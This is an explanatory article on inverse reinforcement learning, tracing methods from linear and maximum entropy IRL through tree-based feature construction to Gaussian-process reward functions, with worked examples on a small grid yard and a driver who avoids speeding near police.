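# Inverse reinforcement learning with Gaussian-process and neural-network reward functions

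## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, such as a person driving a car or flying a helicopter. A reward function assigns a number to each situation an agent can be in, and the inferred one should explain what the person did. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, stated the IRL problem and gave three algorithms for it. Early methods wrote the reward as a weighted sum of hand-picked features. Later ones used a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) or a neural network, which can represent far more rewards. This flexibility makes the problem more ambiguous, because behaviour usually fits more than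 one reward even among the simple ones.

### A yard with six cells

Most work on IRL describes behaviour with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. One example is a delivery robot that can only move up or right as it crosses a small yard from a start cell to a depot.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | dry (value 8.1) | dry (value 9) | depot (value 10) |
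| Bottom row | start (value 7.29) | mud (value 7.1) | mud (value 8) |

The six cells are the states, and "up" and "right" are the actions. The dynamics are the probabilities of the next state, given the current state and action. In this yard every move succeeds, so the probabilities are all 0 or 1; on ice, "right" might succeed only 70% of the time. The reward function r(s) is 10 at the depot, where the trip ends, −1 in each muddy cell and 0 elsewhere. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces rewards more the later they arrive. With γ = 0.9, a reward three moves away is multiplied by 0.9³ = 0.729.

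A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function V(s) is the discounted sum of rewards that the robot can expect if it starts in s and follows the policy from there. The best achievable values obey Bellman's equation:

V(s) = r(s) + γ maxₐ E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and E averages over the dynamics. In the yard, we can calculate each cell's value by working backwards from the depot. The top middle cell is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the top left cell 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The right-hand muddy cell is worth −1 + 9 = 8. The middle muddy cell is worth −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1, because going up from there is better than continuing through the mud. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the state that action a leads to. At the start, going up has a Q-value of 7.29 and going right has 6.39, so the optimal policy is to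 go up and then along the top row.

### The inverse problem

In IRL, the reward is unknown. We are given the states and actions, the dynamics, the discount factor, and a set of demonstrations, which are sequences of states and actions recorded from a demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrations are ten trips: eight over the top, one through the middle muddy cell and then up, and one through both muddy cells. IRL uses this information to infer a reward function r that explains the trips.

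More than one reward function can explain the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, and in the yard the best route is the same whether the depot is worth 3 or 300.

A program could avoid that trouble by learning which action the demonstrator takes in each state, an approach called imitation learning or behavioural cloning. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used highway driving to explain why the reward is still worth learning. Retracing a good driver's path is useless because the traffic differs every time, but the things the driver cares about, such as distance to the next car, speed and staying off the kerb, carry over. They also admitted that, although they were competent drivers, they could not confidently write down a reward for driving well.

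Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that even a slight change in an MDP's dynamics can spoil a policy, with no straightforward way to repair it, whereas the reward still applies and the MDP only needs to be solved again. If rain floods the top row of the yard, the rule "go up at the start" may be bad advice, but the reward of −1 for mud is still correct.

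Economists also use the reward to predict how people would respond to things that have never happened. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of Danish car taxes, which had varied too little for past data to show directly what a cut would do. The researchers estimated what car owners wanted and then computed how they would behave under other tax rates. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a reward with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

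All of this assumes that the learned reward is close enough to the demonstrator's own in the respects that matter. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of route and activity models, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that reproducing observed paths is not the same as recovering preferences. A reward that fits today's traffic well may lead to wrong predictions about the effects of a toll or a road closure.

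### Weighted sums of features

To make the search manageable, the early methods assumed a linear reward:

r(s) = w·f(s) = w₁f₁(s) + … + wₖfₖ(s)

The features f₁ to fₖ are known functions of the state, and the method must find the weights w. Two features are enough for the yard. Feature f₁ is 1 in mud and 0 elsewhere, and f₂ is 1 at the depot and 0 elsewhere. Their true weights are −1 and 10.

Ng and Russell began with the case in which the demonstrator's whole policy is known and is optimal. Write R for the vector of rewards, one entry per state. Let P₁ be the matrix of next-state probabilities under the demonstrated actions, and Pₐ the matrix under some other action a. The demonstrated policy's values satisfy V = R + γP₁V, which gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, notes in the proof, the reward of the current state is the same whichever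 action one takes, so it drops out of the comparison between actions. The policy is therefore optimal exactly when the demonstrated action leads to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every a, in every entry

Everything here except R is known, and R enters linearly, so finding a reward is a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. The zero reward also satisfies the constraints, so the method needs a criterion for choosing among the possible rewards. Ng and Russell, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains, maximised the gap between the best action and the next best while penalising the total size of the rewards. The penalty pushes most entries of R to zero, and a bound on each reward stops the gap from growing without limit. For the more realistic case, with sampled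 trips instead of a full policy, they switched to the linear reward and alternated between finding weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy generated so far and generating the best policy for those weights.

Preferring a large gap is a heuristic, and Ng and Russell presented it as one. The assumption that the demonstrations are optimal is a bigger problem, because the robot takes three different routes in the ten recorded trips, and all three are optimal only if the mud weight is zero.

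Abbeel and Ng aimed to match the demonstrator's performance rather than recover the true weights. With a linear reward, the value of a policy π from the start is w·μ(π), where μ(π) is the vector of feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. The route through both muddy cells accumulates 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 units of mud and 0.729 units of depot, so its value is −1.71 + 7.29 = 5.58. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under every w, so a learner can do as well as the demonstrator by matching the demonstrator's feature expectations, without knowing w.

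Their algorithm keeps a growing set of policies. In each round, it finds the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy in the set by the largest margin. If that margin is below a tolerance ε, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it solves the MDP for those weights, adds the resulting policy to the set and repeats. It returns a random mixture of the policies found, and the agent draws one from this mixture at the start of each trip.

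Abbeel and Ng proved that this method terminates, and that 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough for the mixture to perform within ε of the demonstrator with probability 1 − δ. For two features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 7,000 trips. This is a worst-case bound, and far fewer may be enough in practice. Their test problem was a grid of 128 by 128 cells in which 30 per cent of moves went in a random direction, with one feature for each of 64 square regions and a reward in only a few of them. The guarantee covers only performance, and they stated that the method need not recover the underlying reward.

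### Maximum entropy IRL

Different policies can match the same feature averages, and feature matching gives no reason to prefer one over another. Without discounting, for example, the ten trips cross an average of 0.3 muddy cells each. A policy that goes over the top 70 per cent of the time and otherwise crosses one muddy cell has the same average, as does one that goes over the top 85 per cent of the time and otherwise crosses both.

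In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) chose the highest-entropy distribution over paths among all those that match the demonstrated features. This distribution favors some paths over others only as far as the matching requires. When the dynamics are deterministic, the probability of a path is proportional to exp(w·f), where f is now the feature counts summed along the path. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and paths with higher reward are exponentially more likely. Finding this distribution is equivalent to choosing the w that makes the demonstrations most probable, so the method is also maximum likelihood estimation.

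For random dynamics, the 2008 paper used an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. Ziebart later replaced it with a version based on causal entropy, which measures only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what the agent can see when it makes them. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the entropy of whole trajectories also includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. The two versions are the same when the dynamics are deterministic.

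The causal version rests on two equations, the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s,a) = r(s) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

They differ from Bellman's original only in that a log-sum-exp, a smoothed maximum, replaces the maximum. The policy that goes with them is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

This is the soft-optimal policy. Better actions are more likely, but none has probability zero, so the model can treat the robot's muddy trips as mistakes, whereas Ng and Russell's first condition would have to rule them out. When the actions in a state differ greatly in value, the policy is nearly deterministic, and when they are about equally good, it chooses each with nearly equal probability. Multiplying every reward by ten therefore changes the predictions by making mistakes rarer. Economists had independently derived the same choice probabilities. Rawat and Rust show that these probabilities follow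 if the decision-maker maximises a reward that includes random shocks, drawn from a particular distribution, that an observer cannot see.

The log-likelihood of the demonstrations, in the form that Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, use, adds up the log-probability of every recorded action:

log P(D|r) = Σ (Q(s,a) − V(s)), summed over all recorded pairs (s,a)

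To fit w one needs the slope of this expression. Take deterministic dynamics and γ = 1, which is allowed in the yard because every trip ends after three moves. Then Q(sₜ,aₜ) = w·f(sₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁). In the sum along one trip, each V cancels against the one from the next step, apart from the first, and the trip's log-likelihood reduces to

w·(feature counts along the trip) − V(start)

The slope of the first part is just the demonstrated feature counts. For the second part, differentiating the log-sum-exp weights each action by its probability under the soft-optimal policy:

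∇V(s) = f(s) + Σₐ π(a|s) ∇V(s′)

Apply this repeatedly, state after state, and the right-hand side adds up the features that the policy can expect to meet from the start onwards. Averaged over trips, then,

gradient = demonstrated feature counts − expected feature counts

If the demonstrator met less mud than the current model predicts, the mud weight goes down. At the best w, the demonstrated and predicted feature counts are equal, which is feature matching again. Gleave and Toyer derive the general case. A discount factor below 1 requires weighting each step's log-probability by γᵗ and discounting the counts. With random dynamics, the identity holds on average over many demonstrations. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) applies the same recursion to any reward that is differentiable in its parameters. The gradient of the reward with respect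 to those parameters replaces the feature vector f(s), so the method can be used with a neural network.

In the yard example, the first step of the calculation starts with both weights at zero. The middle muddy cell has two ways onward, so its soft value is log 2. The start has soft value log(e⁰ + e^(log 2)) = log 3, and the policy there goes up with probability 1/3 and right with probability 2/3. The three routes are equally likely, so the expected mud count is (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1. The demonstrated count is 0.3, so the gradient for mud is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. Every trip reaches the depot once, in both the data and the model, so the gradient for the depot is always zero and its weight stays at zero.

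A step of size 1 sets the mud weight to −0.7. This gives the routes probabilities of 0.57, 0.28 and 0.14, lowers the expected mud count to 0.57, and raises the average log-likelihood per trip from −1.10 to −0.77. Further steps converge on a weight of about −1.34, where the expected count is 0.3 and the log-likelihood is −0.69. In the fitted model, 75 per cent of trips go over the top, 20 per cent through one muddy cell and 5 per cent through both, compared with 80, 10 and 10 per cent in the record. The fit matches the average mud count but not the frequency of each route, because mud is the only feature on which the routes differ.

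Larger problems have too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues used a backward pass over the states to get the action probabilities and a forward pass to get the expected number of visits to each state. Both passes must run again at every gradient step because changing the weights changes the policy. With a generic table of transition probabilities, the operations in a single backward sweep grow in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

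They tested the method on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. They modelled the road network as a deterministic MDP with over 300,000 states, one per road segment, and used 22 features to describe the type of road, its speed, its lanes and the turns between segments. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, the model predicted the routes of 7,403 others from their origins and destinations. On average, its most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's own, and 53.0 per cent of the predictions shared at least 90 per cent. Choosing the fastest route by road speed gave 72.4 and 43.1 per cent on the same two measures.

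The closest competing method, at 77.7 and 50.8 per cent, took its weights from a model in which drivers choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its ordinary Q-value, computed with the hard maximum. In the yard example with all rewards at zero, this model gives the two first actions equal probability, so the top route gets probability 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each, although nothing distinguishes the three. Maximum entropy IRL gives each route 1/3. Its improvement over the competing method was statistically significant but only about one percentage point in distance. The test trips ran on the same roads as the training trips, so the result is evidence that the weights predict routes in Pittsburgh, but much weaker evidence that they would do so in another city.

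### Scoring a learned reward

Arora and Doshi point out that comparing the numerical values of a learned reward with those of the true one is a poor test. Adding a constant to a reward everywhere, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change the optimal policy. Yet two rewards that agree almost everywhere can produce quite different behaviour. Counting the states in which two policies disagree is not much better, because a single wrong action may be harmless or may ruin the whole task.

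Levine and colleagues use the expected value difference, a measure that recurs throughout the experiments on nonlinear rewards. It is the expected true reward of the truly optimal policy minus that of the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. The difference is zero if the learned reward leads to behaviour as good as the best. They use the ordinary optimal policy even for methods that model the demonstrator as soft-optimal, to avoid penalising older methods that don't use the soft model.

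Suppose a method correctly recovers the depot's reward of 10 but sets the mud weight to −0.3 instead of −1. With γ = 0.9, the best route still goes over the top, so the expected value difference is zero. If the method got the sign wrong and the learned reward favoured mud, the best route under that reward would be the one worth 5.58, for a difference of 7.29 − 5.58 = 1.71.

The first of those results makes the method look better than it is, because the learned mud weight is wrong by a factor of three. This error can change the robot's choice in a second yard, where the short way still crosses two muddy cells but the dry way takes five moves. Under the true reward, the dry way is worth 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90 and the muddy way 5.58, so the robot should take the dry way. Under the learned reward, the muddy way is worth 6.78, so the robot takes it and gets 0.32 less true reward.

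A learned reward tied to the wrong features can do well in the environment that supplied the demonstrations but badly in others. Levine and colleagues therefore score each reward in that training environment and in four transfer environments, which they generate at random with the same kinds of features in different places. They repeat every test eight times.

Computing the expected value difference requires the true reward, so experimenters can use this measure only when they defined the reward themselves. With human demonstrators there is usually no true reward to compare against, so experiments instead measure how well the model predicts behaviour, as with the taxis.

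## Why weighted sums of features fail, and the first nonlinear rewards

A weighted sum gives each feature the same effect wherever it occurs. Mud costs 1 in every cell of the yard, so a linear reward captures it exactly. A linear reward fails when the effect of one feature depends on another. Take a driver who likes speed, but not near the police:

| | Away from police | Near police |
|---|---|---|
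| Fast | 1 | −1 |
| Slow | 0 | 0 |

Let "fast" and "near" be features that are 1 when true and 0 otherwise. An additive reward has the form c + w₁·fast + w₂·near. Its values for "fast, near" and "slow, away" add up to 2c + w₁ + w₂, and so do its values for "fast, away" and "slow, near". Every additive reward therefore has equal diagonal sums. In the table these sums are −1 and 1, so no choice of weights can produce the table's rewards.

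The error may not show in the demonstrated environment. Suppose the driver circles a ring road, half of which lies near a parked police car, and each half takes one time step at high speed or two at low speed. The best policy is to speed on the open half and slow down near the police, which earns 1 every three steps. Speeding all the way round earns 1 − 1 = 0. An additive reward that gives 1 for speed and 5 for being near the police also favours this policy, which then earns 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 in three steps, or 3.67 per step, against 3.5 for always speeding and 2.5 for never speeding. But it reproduces the driver's behaviour only because slowing down prolongs the time near the police. If a second ring road without police opened nearby, the real driver would switch to it, while a car following the learned reward would stay on the first.

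Adding the product fast × near, which is 1 only when both features are true, lets a weighted sum express the reward: r = fast − 2·fast·near. Supplying all such products in advance would let a weighted sum represent any function of the features. But d binary features have 2^d products, counting the constant and the single features, so 30 features have more than a billion. The demonstrations also visit only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, so they provide no information about most of the weights.

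### Learning features from the planner's errors

An alternative is to build only the feature combinations needed to fit the demonstrations. One line of work began with maximum margin planning, which looks for costs (negative rewards) that give the demonstrated path a lower total cost than any other. To rule out zero cost everywhere, the method subtracts 1 from the cost of every cell off the demonstrated path during training. The demonstrated path must still have the lowest total, so the more cells an alternative differs in, the larger the margin between their original costs has to be.

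The original method used linear costs. In 2007, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, introduced MMPBoost, which repeats four steps:

1. Fit the weights of the current features, and plan the cheapest path with the handicap in place.
2. Label the feature values along the planned path +1, because their cost should rise, and those along the demonstrated path −1, because theirs should fall.
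3. Train a classifier or a small regression tree, which predicts a number through a series of yes/no splits, to predict these labels from the original features.
4. Evaluate the result in every cell and add it to the list of features.

Suppose the current costs in the police example favour speed everywhere. The planner then speeds past the police, whereas the demonstrator slowed down, so "fast, near" gets the label +1 and "slow, near" gets −1. The two paths agree on the open road, so the labels cancel there. A tree that splits on "near" and then on "fast" can reproduce this pattern. Its output, combined with the original features, supplies the missing product.

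MMPBoost takes maps with features, demonstrated paths and a planner, and fits a cost that is a weighted sum of small trees. In one test, people drew paths on a grey aerial photograph. The only features were the brightness of the image, five blurred copies of the image and a constant. Linear maximum margin planning found nothing better than a nearly uniform cost, so its paths were straight lines. MMPBoost, with trees of ten leaves, followed the human paths well, and the first feature it built was largely a road detector. MMPBoost also outperformed a linear cost with extra features hand-designed for this imagery.

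*Learning to Search* (Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, 2009) describes LEARCH, which drops the weight-refitting step. Each round trains a regressor on the same +1 and −1 labels and adds a small multiple of the regressor's output to the logarithm of the cost. Taking the exponential keeps every cost positive, as many path planners require, and allows costs to differ by large factors.

In the yard, one round is enough if the demonstration is the dry route. Every route includes the start and the depot, so their costs can be ignored. All costs begin at 1, and the handicap lowers the cost of the muddy cells to 0, so the planner goes through both of them. Mud gets the label +1 and the dry top row gets −1. With a step of 0.5, the cost of a muddy cell becomes e^0.5 = 1.65 and that of a dry cell e^−0.5 = 0.61. The handicap then lowers the cost of a muddy cell to 0.65. The dry route now costs 1.21, the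 route through one muddy cell 1.26 and the route through both 1.30, so the planner chooses the demonstrated route and the updates stop.

With a linear regressor, LEARCH's cost is exp(w·f), which is nonlinear but still cannot express the driver's preference. The ratio between the costs of fast and slow driving is the same near the police as away from them, so whichever speed has the lower cost in one place also has it in the other. A tree or a neural network removes this limit. LEARCH's costs must also be positive, so it cannot represent a preference for going out of the way to visit any place other than the goal. Both LEARCH and MMPBoost return a single best path and, unlike maximum entropy IRL, do not assign probabilities to the other paths.

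Ratliff and colleagues found LEARCH simpler than MMPBoost, faster to converge and usually better in its final result. They used it to turn aerial and satellite data into cost maps for Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle. On two courses, Crusher drove slightly farther with the learned map than with a hand-engineered one, but incurred 23 and 15 per cent less cost. Crusher's onboard perception system, which took years to engineer, measured the cost. Two courses are a small sample, although Crusher also drove more than 600 monitored kilometres with LEARCH maps.

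In these experiments, nonlinear regressors often fitted the training paths better than linear ones but fitted new paths worse. The best overall choice was a mostly linear log-cost with a few simple trees added as features.

### Trees over the whole state space

MMPBoost learns only from the cells on the planned and demonstrated paths, and it has no way to discard irrelevant features. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) addressed both problems with FIRL, a method they proposed in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. FIRL takes as input a large collection of component features, many of which may be irrelevant, and example traces from an optimal policy.

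FIRL alternates between two phases. The optimisation phase assigns a reward to every state so that the demonstrated actions are optimal, keeping the rewards as close as possible to what the current features can represent. The fitting phase grows a regression tree that predicts these rewards from the component features. Each leaf corresponds to a conjunction, such as "fast and near police", and the leaves become the next round's features.

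The method was compared with MMPBoost on a simulated highway. Both demonstrators drive fast, but the "lawful" one slows down in the right lane and the "outlaw" slows down near the police.

| | Lawful: mispredictions | Lawful: average speed | Outlaw: mispredictions | Outlaw: average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0% | 2.41 | 0% | 2.38 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 2.31 | 24.2% | 2.38 |
| MMPBoost, started from one speed feature | 24.1% | 2.41 | 24.8% | 2.54 |
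| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 1.07 | 26.7% | 1.06 |
| Linear maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 1.07 | 27.2% | 1.06 |

Standard MMPBoost did no better than the linear method, and in both cases the car soon slowed to the minimum speed of 1. Levine and colleagues then helped MMPBoost by starting it from a single feature they knew to be relevant. Its average speed in the lawful task now matched the demonstrator's, but the car sometimes sped in the right lane, and in the outlaw task it often sped near the police. FIRL's misprediction rates were only about one percentage point lower than the assisted version's, so they hardly reflect this difference in driving.

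Trees have the opposite weakness to weighted sums. A single tree can represent the police rule with three leaves (slow, fast and away, fast and near), but it handles sums badly because each state falls into exactly one leaf. Suppose the driver also dislikes five unrelated things, such as the right lane or a motorcycle ahead, each by a different amount. A weighted sum needs five more weights. A single tree has to repeat its splits under every branch, and if all the combinations give different totals, it needs 3 × 2⁵ = 96 leaves. FIRL can represent such a reward in principle, but it needs demonstrations that cover all those leaves.

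### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

Flexible rewards are more sensitive to errors in the demonstrations. Levine and colleagues point out in their later work on Gaussian processes that FIRL and the margin methods that construct features all assume that the demonstrator behaves optimally.

If mud is the only feature, a margin method must accept a penalty for the robot's one trip through both muddy cells. With more features and a tree, it can fit the trip instead. If a bin happened to stand beside the mud that day, the tree can give mud next to a bin a higher reward than other mud. This lowers the training error, but it treats a slip as a preference, and the robot will then head for mud beside bins in other yards. FIRL is even less able to ignore the slip, since its optimisation phase looks for rewards that make the demonstrated actions optimal. Each mistake fitted this way can require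 another split.

Levine and colleagues give an example from a grid world of coloured objects, where FIRL fitted an overly complex reward under which the imperfect demonstrator was optimal. Maximum entropy IRL could have treated the demonstrator's suboptimal actions as mistakes.

Ratliff and colleagues observed that people often draw paths a few per cent longer than necessary, for instance by staying well clear of an obstacle on uniform grass. No positive cost for grass can make the longer path optimal. If the drawn path crosses twelve cells of grass and the planned path crosses ten, each round has twelve labels for lowering the cost of grass and ten for raising it. The cost therefore keeps falling towards zero, which interferes with learning from other examples in which the demonstrator avoided grass. LEARCH includes two partial remedies. It divides each path's labels by the overall size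 of its visit counts, which removes the imbalance, and it replaces the drawn path with the cheapest path inside a narrow corridor around it, which smooths out small wobbles.

Both changes reduced the error on held-out paths, as long as the corridor was not too wide. They deal with small deviations from a sensible route but would do little about a trip that took the wrong route altogether.

### A prior over conjunctions

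*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) takes a probabilistic approach. It starts from binary "atomic" features and writes the reward as a weighted sum of conjunctions of these features or their negations. Several conjunctions can be true in the same state, so the model can represent both the police rule and a list of unrelated dislikes without a leaf for every combination.

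The method has to infer the conjunctions, how many there are, and their weights. Its prior over conjunctions is an Indian buffet process, which sets no fixed limit on their number. The process goes through the atomic features in order, adding the m-th feature to each existing conjunction with probability n/m, where n is the number of earlier features in that conjunction. It then creates a random number of new conjunctions containing the m-th feature, α/m on average. A small α therefore favours few conjunctions. A further prior favours rewards that use few atomic features.

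Choi and Kim model the demonstrator's choices with the hard-maximum model from the Pittsburgh taxi comparison, where a factor η on the Q-values controls how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. They then sample from the posterior, the distribution over rewards given the prior and the data. At each step they propose a random change to the conjunctions and weights, and they are more likely to accept it if the result fits well. Finally, they average the sampled rewards.

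The method can therefore leave a mistake unexplained. Suppose the current reward gives a muddy detour a probability of 0.05, and an extra conjunction would raise it to 0.9 without affecting anything else. The data then favour the extra conjunction by a factor of 18. If the prior makes the more complex reward more than 18 times less likely, the posterior still favours the simpler one, under which the detour is a slip. Ten similar detours would favour the conjunction by a factor of 18¹⁰, which would outweigh almost any prior.

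Choi and Kim tested their method on a grid where the true reward depends on the distances to objects of two colours. The reward is 1 within three cells of the first colour and within two cells of the second, −2 near the first colour only, and 0 elsewhere. The method learned four conjunctions, while FIRL built 21. Two of the four exactly matched the conditions in the true reward and had weights of the right sign. The other two involved a third colour that has no effect on the true reward, so the prior reduced spurious structure but did not eliminate it.

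The method had a lower expected value difference than FIRL both when the demonstrations were optimal and when 20 per cent of the demonstrator's actions were random, so imperfect demonstrations cannot fully explain FIRL's weaker results. Choi and Kim attribute the gap mainly to FIRL's limit of one conjunction per state.

They also fitted 500 taxi trips in San Francisco, on a network of 20,531 road segments. The method predicted 48.7 per cent of route distance correctly, compared with 42.8 per cent for maximum entropy IRL with a linear reward. A Bayesian method with the same kind of choice model and a linear reward reached 46.9 per cent, which leaves about two of the six points of gain for the conjunctions, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.9 on the two methods' figures. The conjunctions are easy to read, however. One penalises turns on a highway but exempts the soft right turn that leads to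 an exit ramp, an exception that separate weights for "highway" and "soft right" cannot express.

Binary features limit both this method and FIRL. Distance to a police car must be encoded as a set of yes/no thresholds, such as "less than three car lengths". A penalty that fades smoothly over ten car lengths then becomes a step function, with a separate threshold for each step, and nothing in the model makes neighbouring steps similar in height.

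## Gaussian-process rewards

To model a penalty that fades with distance from a police car, a reward function should take the distance itself as input and assign similar rewards to similar distances. A Gaussian process (GP) expresses this assumption as a probability distribution over reward functions. In 2011, Levine and colleagues introduced GPIRL, an IRL method that uses a GP for the reward and keeps the soft-optimal model of the demonstrator. It can therefore fit a nonlinear reward and still treat a muddy detour as a mistake. To their knowledge, no earlier method could do both.

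### Gaussian processes and kernels

Under a GP, a function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The mean is usually zero, and the covariances come from a kernel, a function of two inputs. GPIRL's basic kernel is

k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σₖ λₖ(xₖ − x′ₖ)²)

The inputs x and x′ are the feature values of two states. β is the variance of the reward at any one input, and λₖ is the weight of feature k. The rewards of two states with identical features have a correlation of 1. The correlation falls towards zero as the features move apart, and faster for features with larger weights. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends the kernel as an efficient way to encode prior knowledge about a function, because it governs properties such as smoothness.

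Take a single feature x, with β = 1 and λ = 1, and suppose we know the reward at two inputs: 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. Conditioning the joint Gaussian on these two values gives a Gaussian distribution for the reward at any other x:

mean = kₓᵀK⁻¹u

variance = k(x, x) − kₓᵀK⁻¹kₓ

Here u = (0, 1) holds the known rewards, K is the 2 × 2 matrix of covariances between the two known inputs, and kₓ holds the covariances between x and each of them. At x = 0.5, both entries of kₓ are e^−0.125 = 0.88. K⁻¹u works out as (−0.96, 1.58), so the mean is 0.88 × (1.58 − 0.96) = 0.55. A larger feature weight changes the prediction a great deal:

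| Feature weight | Correlation between x = 0 and x = 1 | Mean at x = 0.5 | Standard deviation at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 25 | 0.000004 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

With a weight of 25, the two known rewards provide almost no information half a unit away, so the prediction returns to the prior mean of zero. With a weight of 1, the same thing happens farther out, and the mean is 0.02 at x = 4.

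In GPIRL, inputs like 0 and 1 here are called inducing points, and their rewards determine the predicted reward at every other input. With inducing points at the four combinations of "fast" and "near police", the mean can match any four rewards exactly, including those that no additive reward can match.

### Fitting the process to actions

Ordinary GP regression needs pairs of inputs and outputs. Some related problems provide a form of output. For example, *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) fits a Gaussian model of each step's reward to the recorded total reward of whole episodes. IRL has recorded actions but no recorded rewards, so Levine and colleagues treat the rewards u at the inducing points as unknowns and learn them together with the kernel parameters θ, which are β and the feature weights.

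Any choice of u and θ gives a reward for every state through the formula for the mean:

r = K(r,u)ᵀ K(u,u)⁻¹ u

K(u,u) contains the covariances among the inducing points, and K(r,u) those between the inducing points and all the states. The GP gives a distribution over r, so an exact treatment would average the likelihood of the demonstrations over that distribution. This integral has no closed form, because the likelihood depends on r through the soft Bellman equations. GPIRL instead sets the variance of r to zero and uses only the mean. Levine and colleagues think this is reasonable because they would also use the mean to predict rewards in a new environment.

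The method then maximises

log P(D|r) + log P(u|θ) + log P(θ)

The first term is the maximum entropy log-likelihood of the demonstrations. The second is the GP's log-probability for the inducing rewards, and with n inducing points it equals

−½ uᵀK(u,u)⁻¹u − ½ log|K(u,u)| − (n/2) log 2π

The quadratic part penalises rewards that are large or that differ between highly correlated inputs. The determinant part favours simple kernels, under which the inducing rewards vary together. The last term of the objective, log P(θ), is the log prior on the kernel parameters.

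In each iteration, the program builds the kernel matrices and uses them to compute a reward for every state from u. It then solves the soft Bellman equations for this reward and computes how often the resulting policy would visit each state. Comparing these visits with the demonstrated ones gives the feature-count gradient of maximum entropy IRL, with one indicator feature per state. The chain rule converts this gradient into gradients for u and θ, and L-BFGS, a gradient-based optimiser, updates both.

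The ten trips across the yard show how the likelihood and the GP term balance. Let mud be the only feature, put one inducing point at "dry" and one at "muddy", fix β and λ at 1, and leave out discounting. All three routes have the same length, so the robot's choices depend only on the difference d between the dry and the muddy reward. Apart from constants, the objective is

−3d − 10 log(1 + e^−d + e^−2d) − 0.64d²

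The first two terms are the log-likelihood of ten trips that crossed three muddy cells in total. The third is the smallest GP penalty for a reward difference of d. The maximum is at d = 1.0, with a reward of 0.5 for dry cells and −0.5 for muddy ones. Maximum likelihood alone gave a difference of 1.34. With a hundred trips in the same proportions, GPIRL would give 1.29, because the log-likelihood scales with the number of trips and the GP term does not.

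### Feature weights, and how the objective can fail

The learned weights show which features matter to the demonstrator. If the weight on "next to a bin" is zero, the rewards of muddy cells with and without a bin next to them have a correlation of 1 and must be the same.

Suppose both inducing rewards in the two-point example are 1. Lowering the feature weight from 1 to 0.1 then raises the GP log-probability, without its constant, from −0.39 to 0.66, so the optimiser lowers the weight. If the rewards are instead 0 and 1, the same change reduces the log-probability from −0.56 to −4.08. A feature keeps a high weight only if the reward has to vary with that feature to explain the actions.

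The determinant also lets a reward that explains none of the demonstrations get the highest score. If every inducing reward is zero and all the feature weights shrink towards zero, the quadratic penalty is zero and the log-likelihood of the demonstrations stays finite, at its value for a robot with no preferences. Meanwhile −½ log|K| grows without limit, by 2.3 for every hundredfold cut in the weight in the two-point example. Letting β go to zero has the same effect. Levine and colleagues explain that this does not happen in ordinary GP regression, where the observed outputs have noise and the model has to fit them.

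GPIRL guards against a singular K in two ways. First, it assumes a little noise in the positions of the inducing points, which lowers the correlation between any two of them by a factor that depends on the sum of the feature weights. Without the noise, two inducing points that differed only in irrelevant features would be perfectly correlated, and K would have no inverse. But the noise stops helping when all the weights go to zero together. Second, GPIRL adds a prior term, −½ tr(K⁻²), which is minus half the sum of the squared entries of K⁻¹. These entries become infinite when one inducing reward determines another. In the two-point example, cutting the weight from 1 to 0.01 raises the determinant term by about 2 but lowers the prior term by about 20,000.

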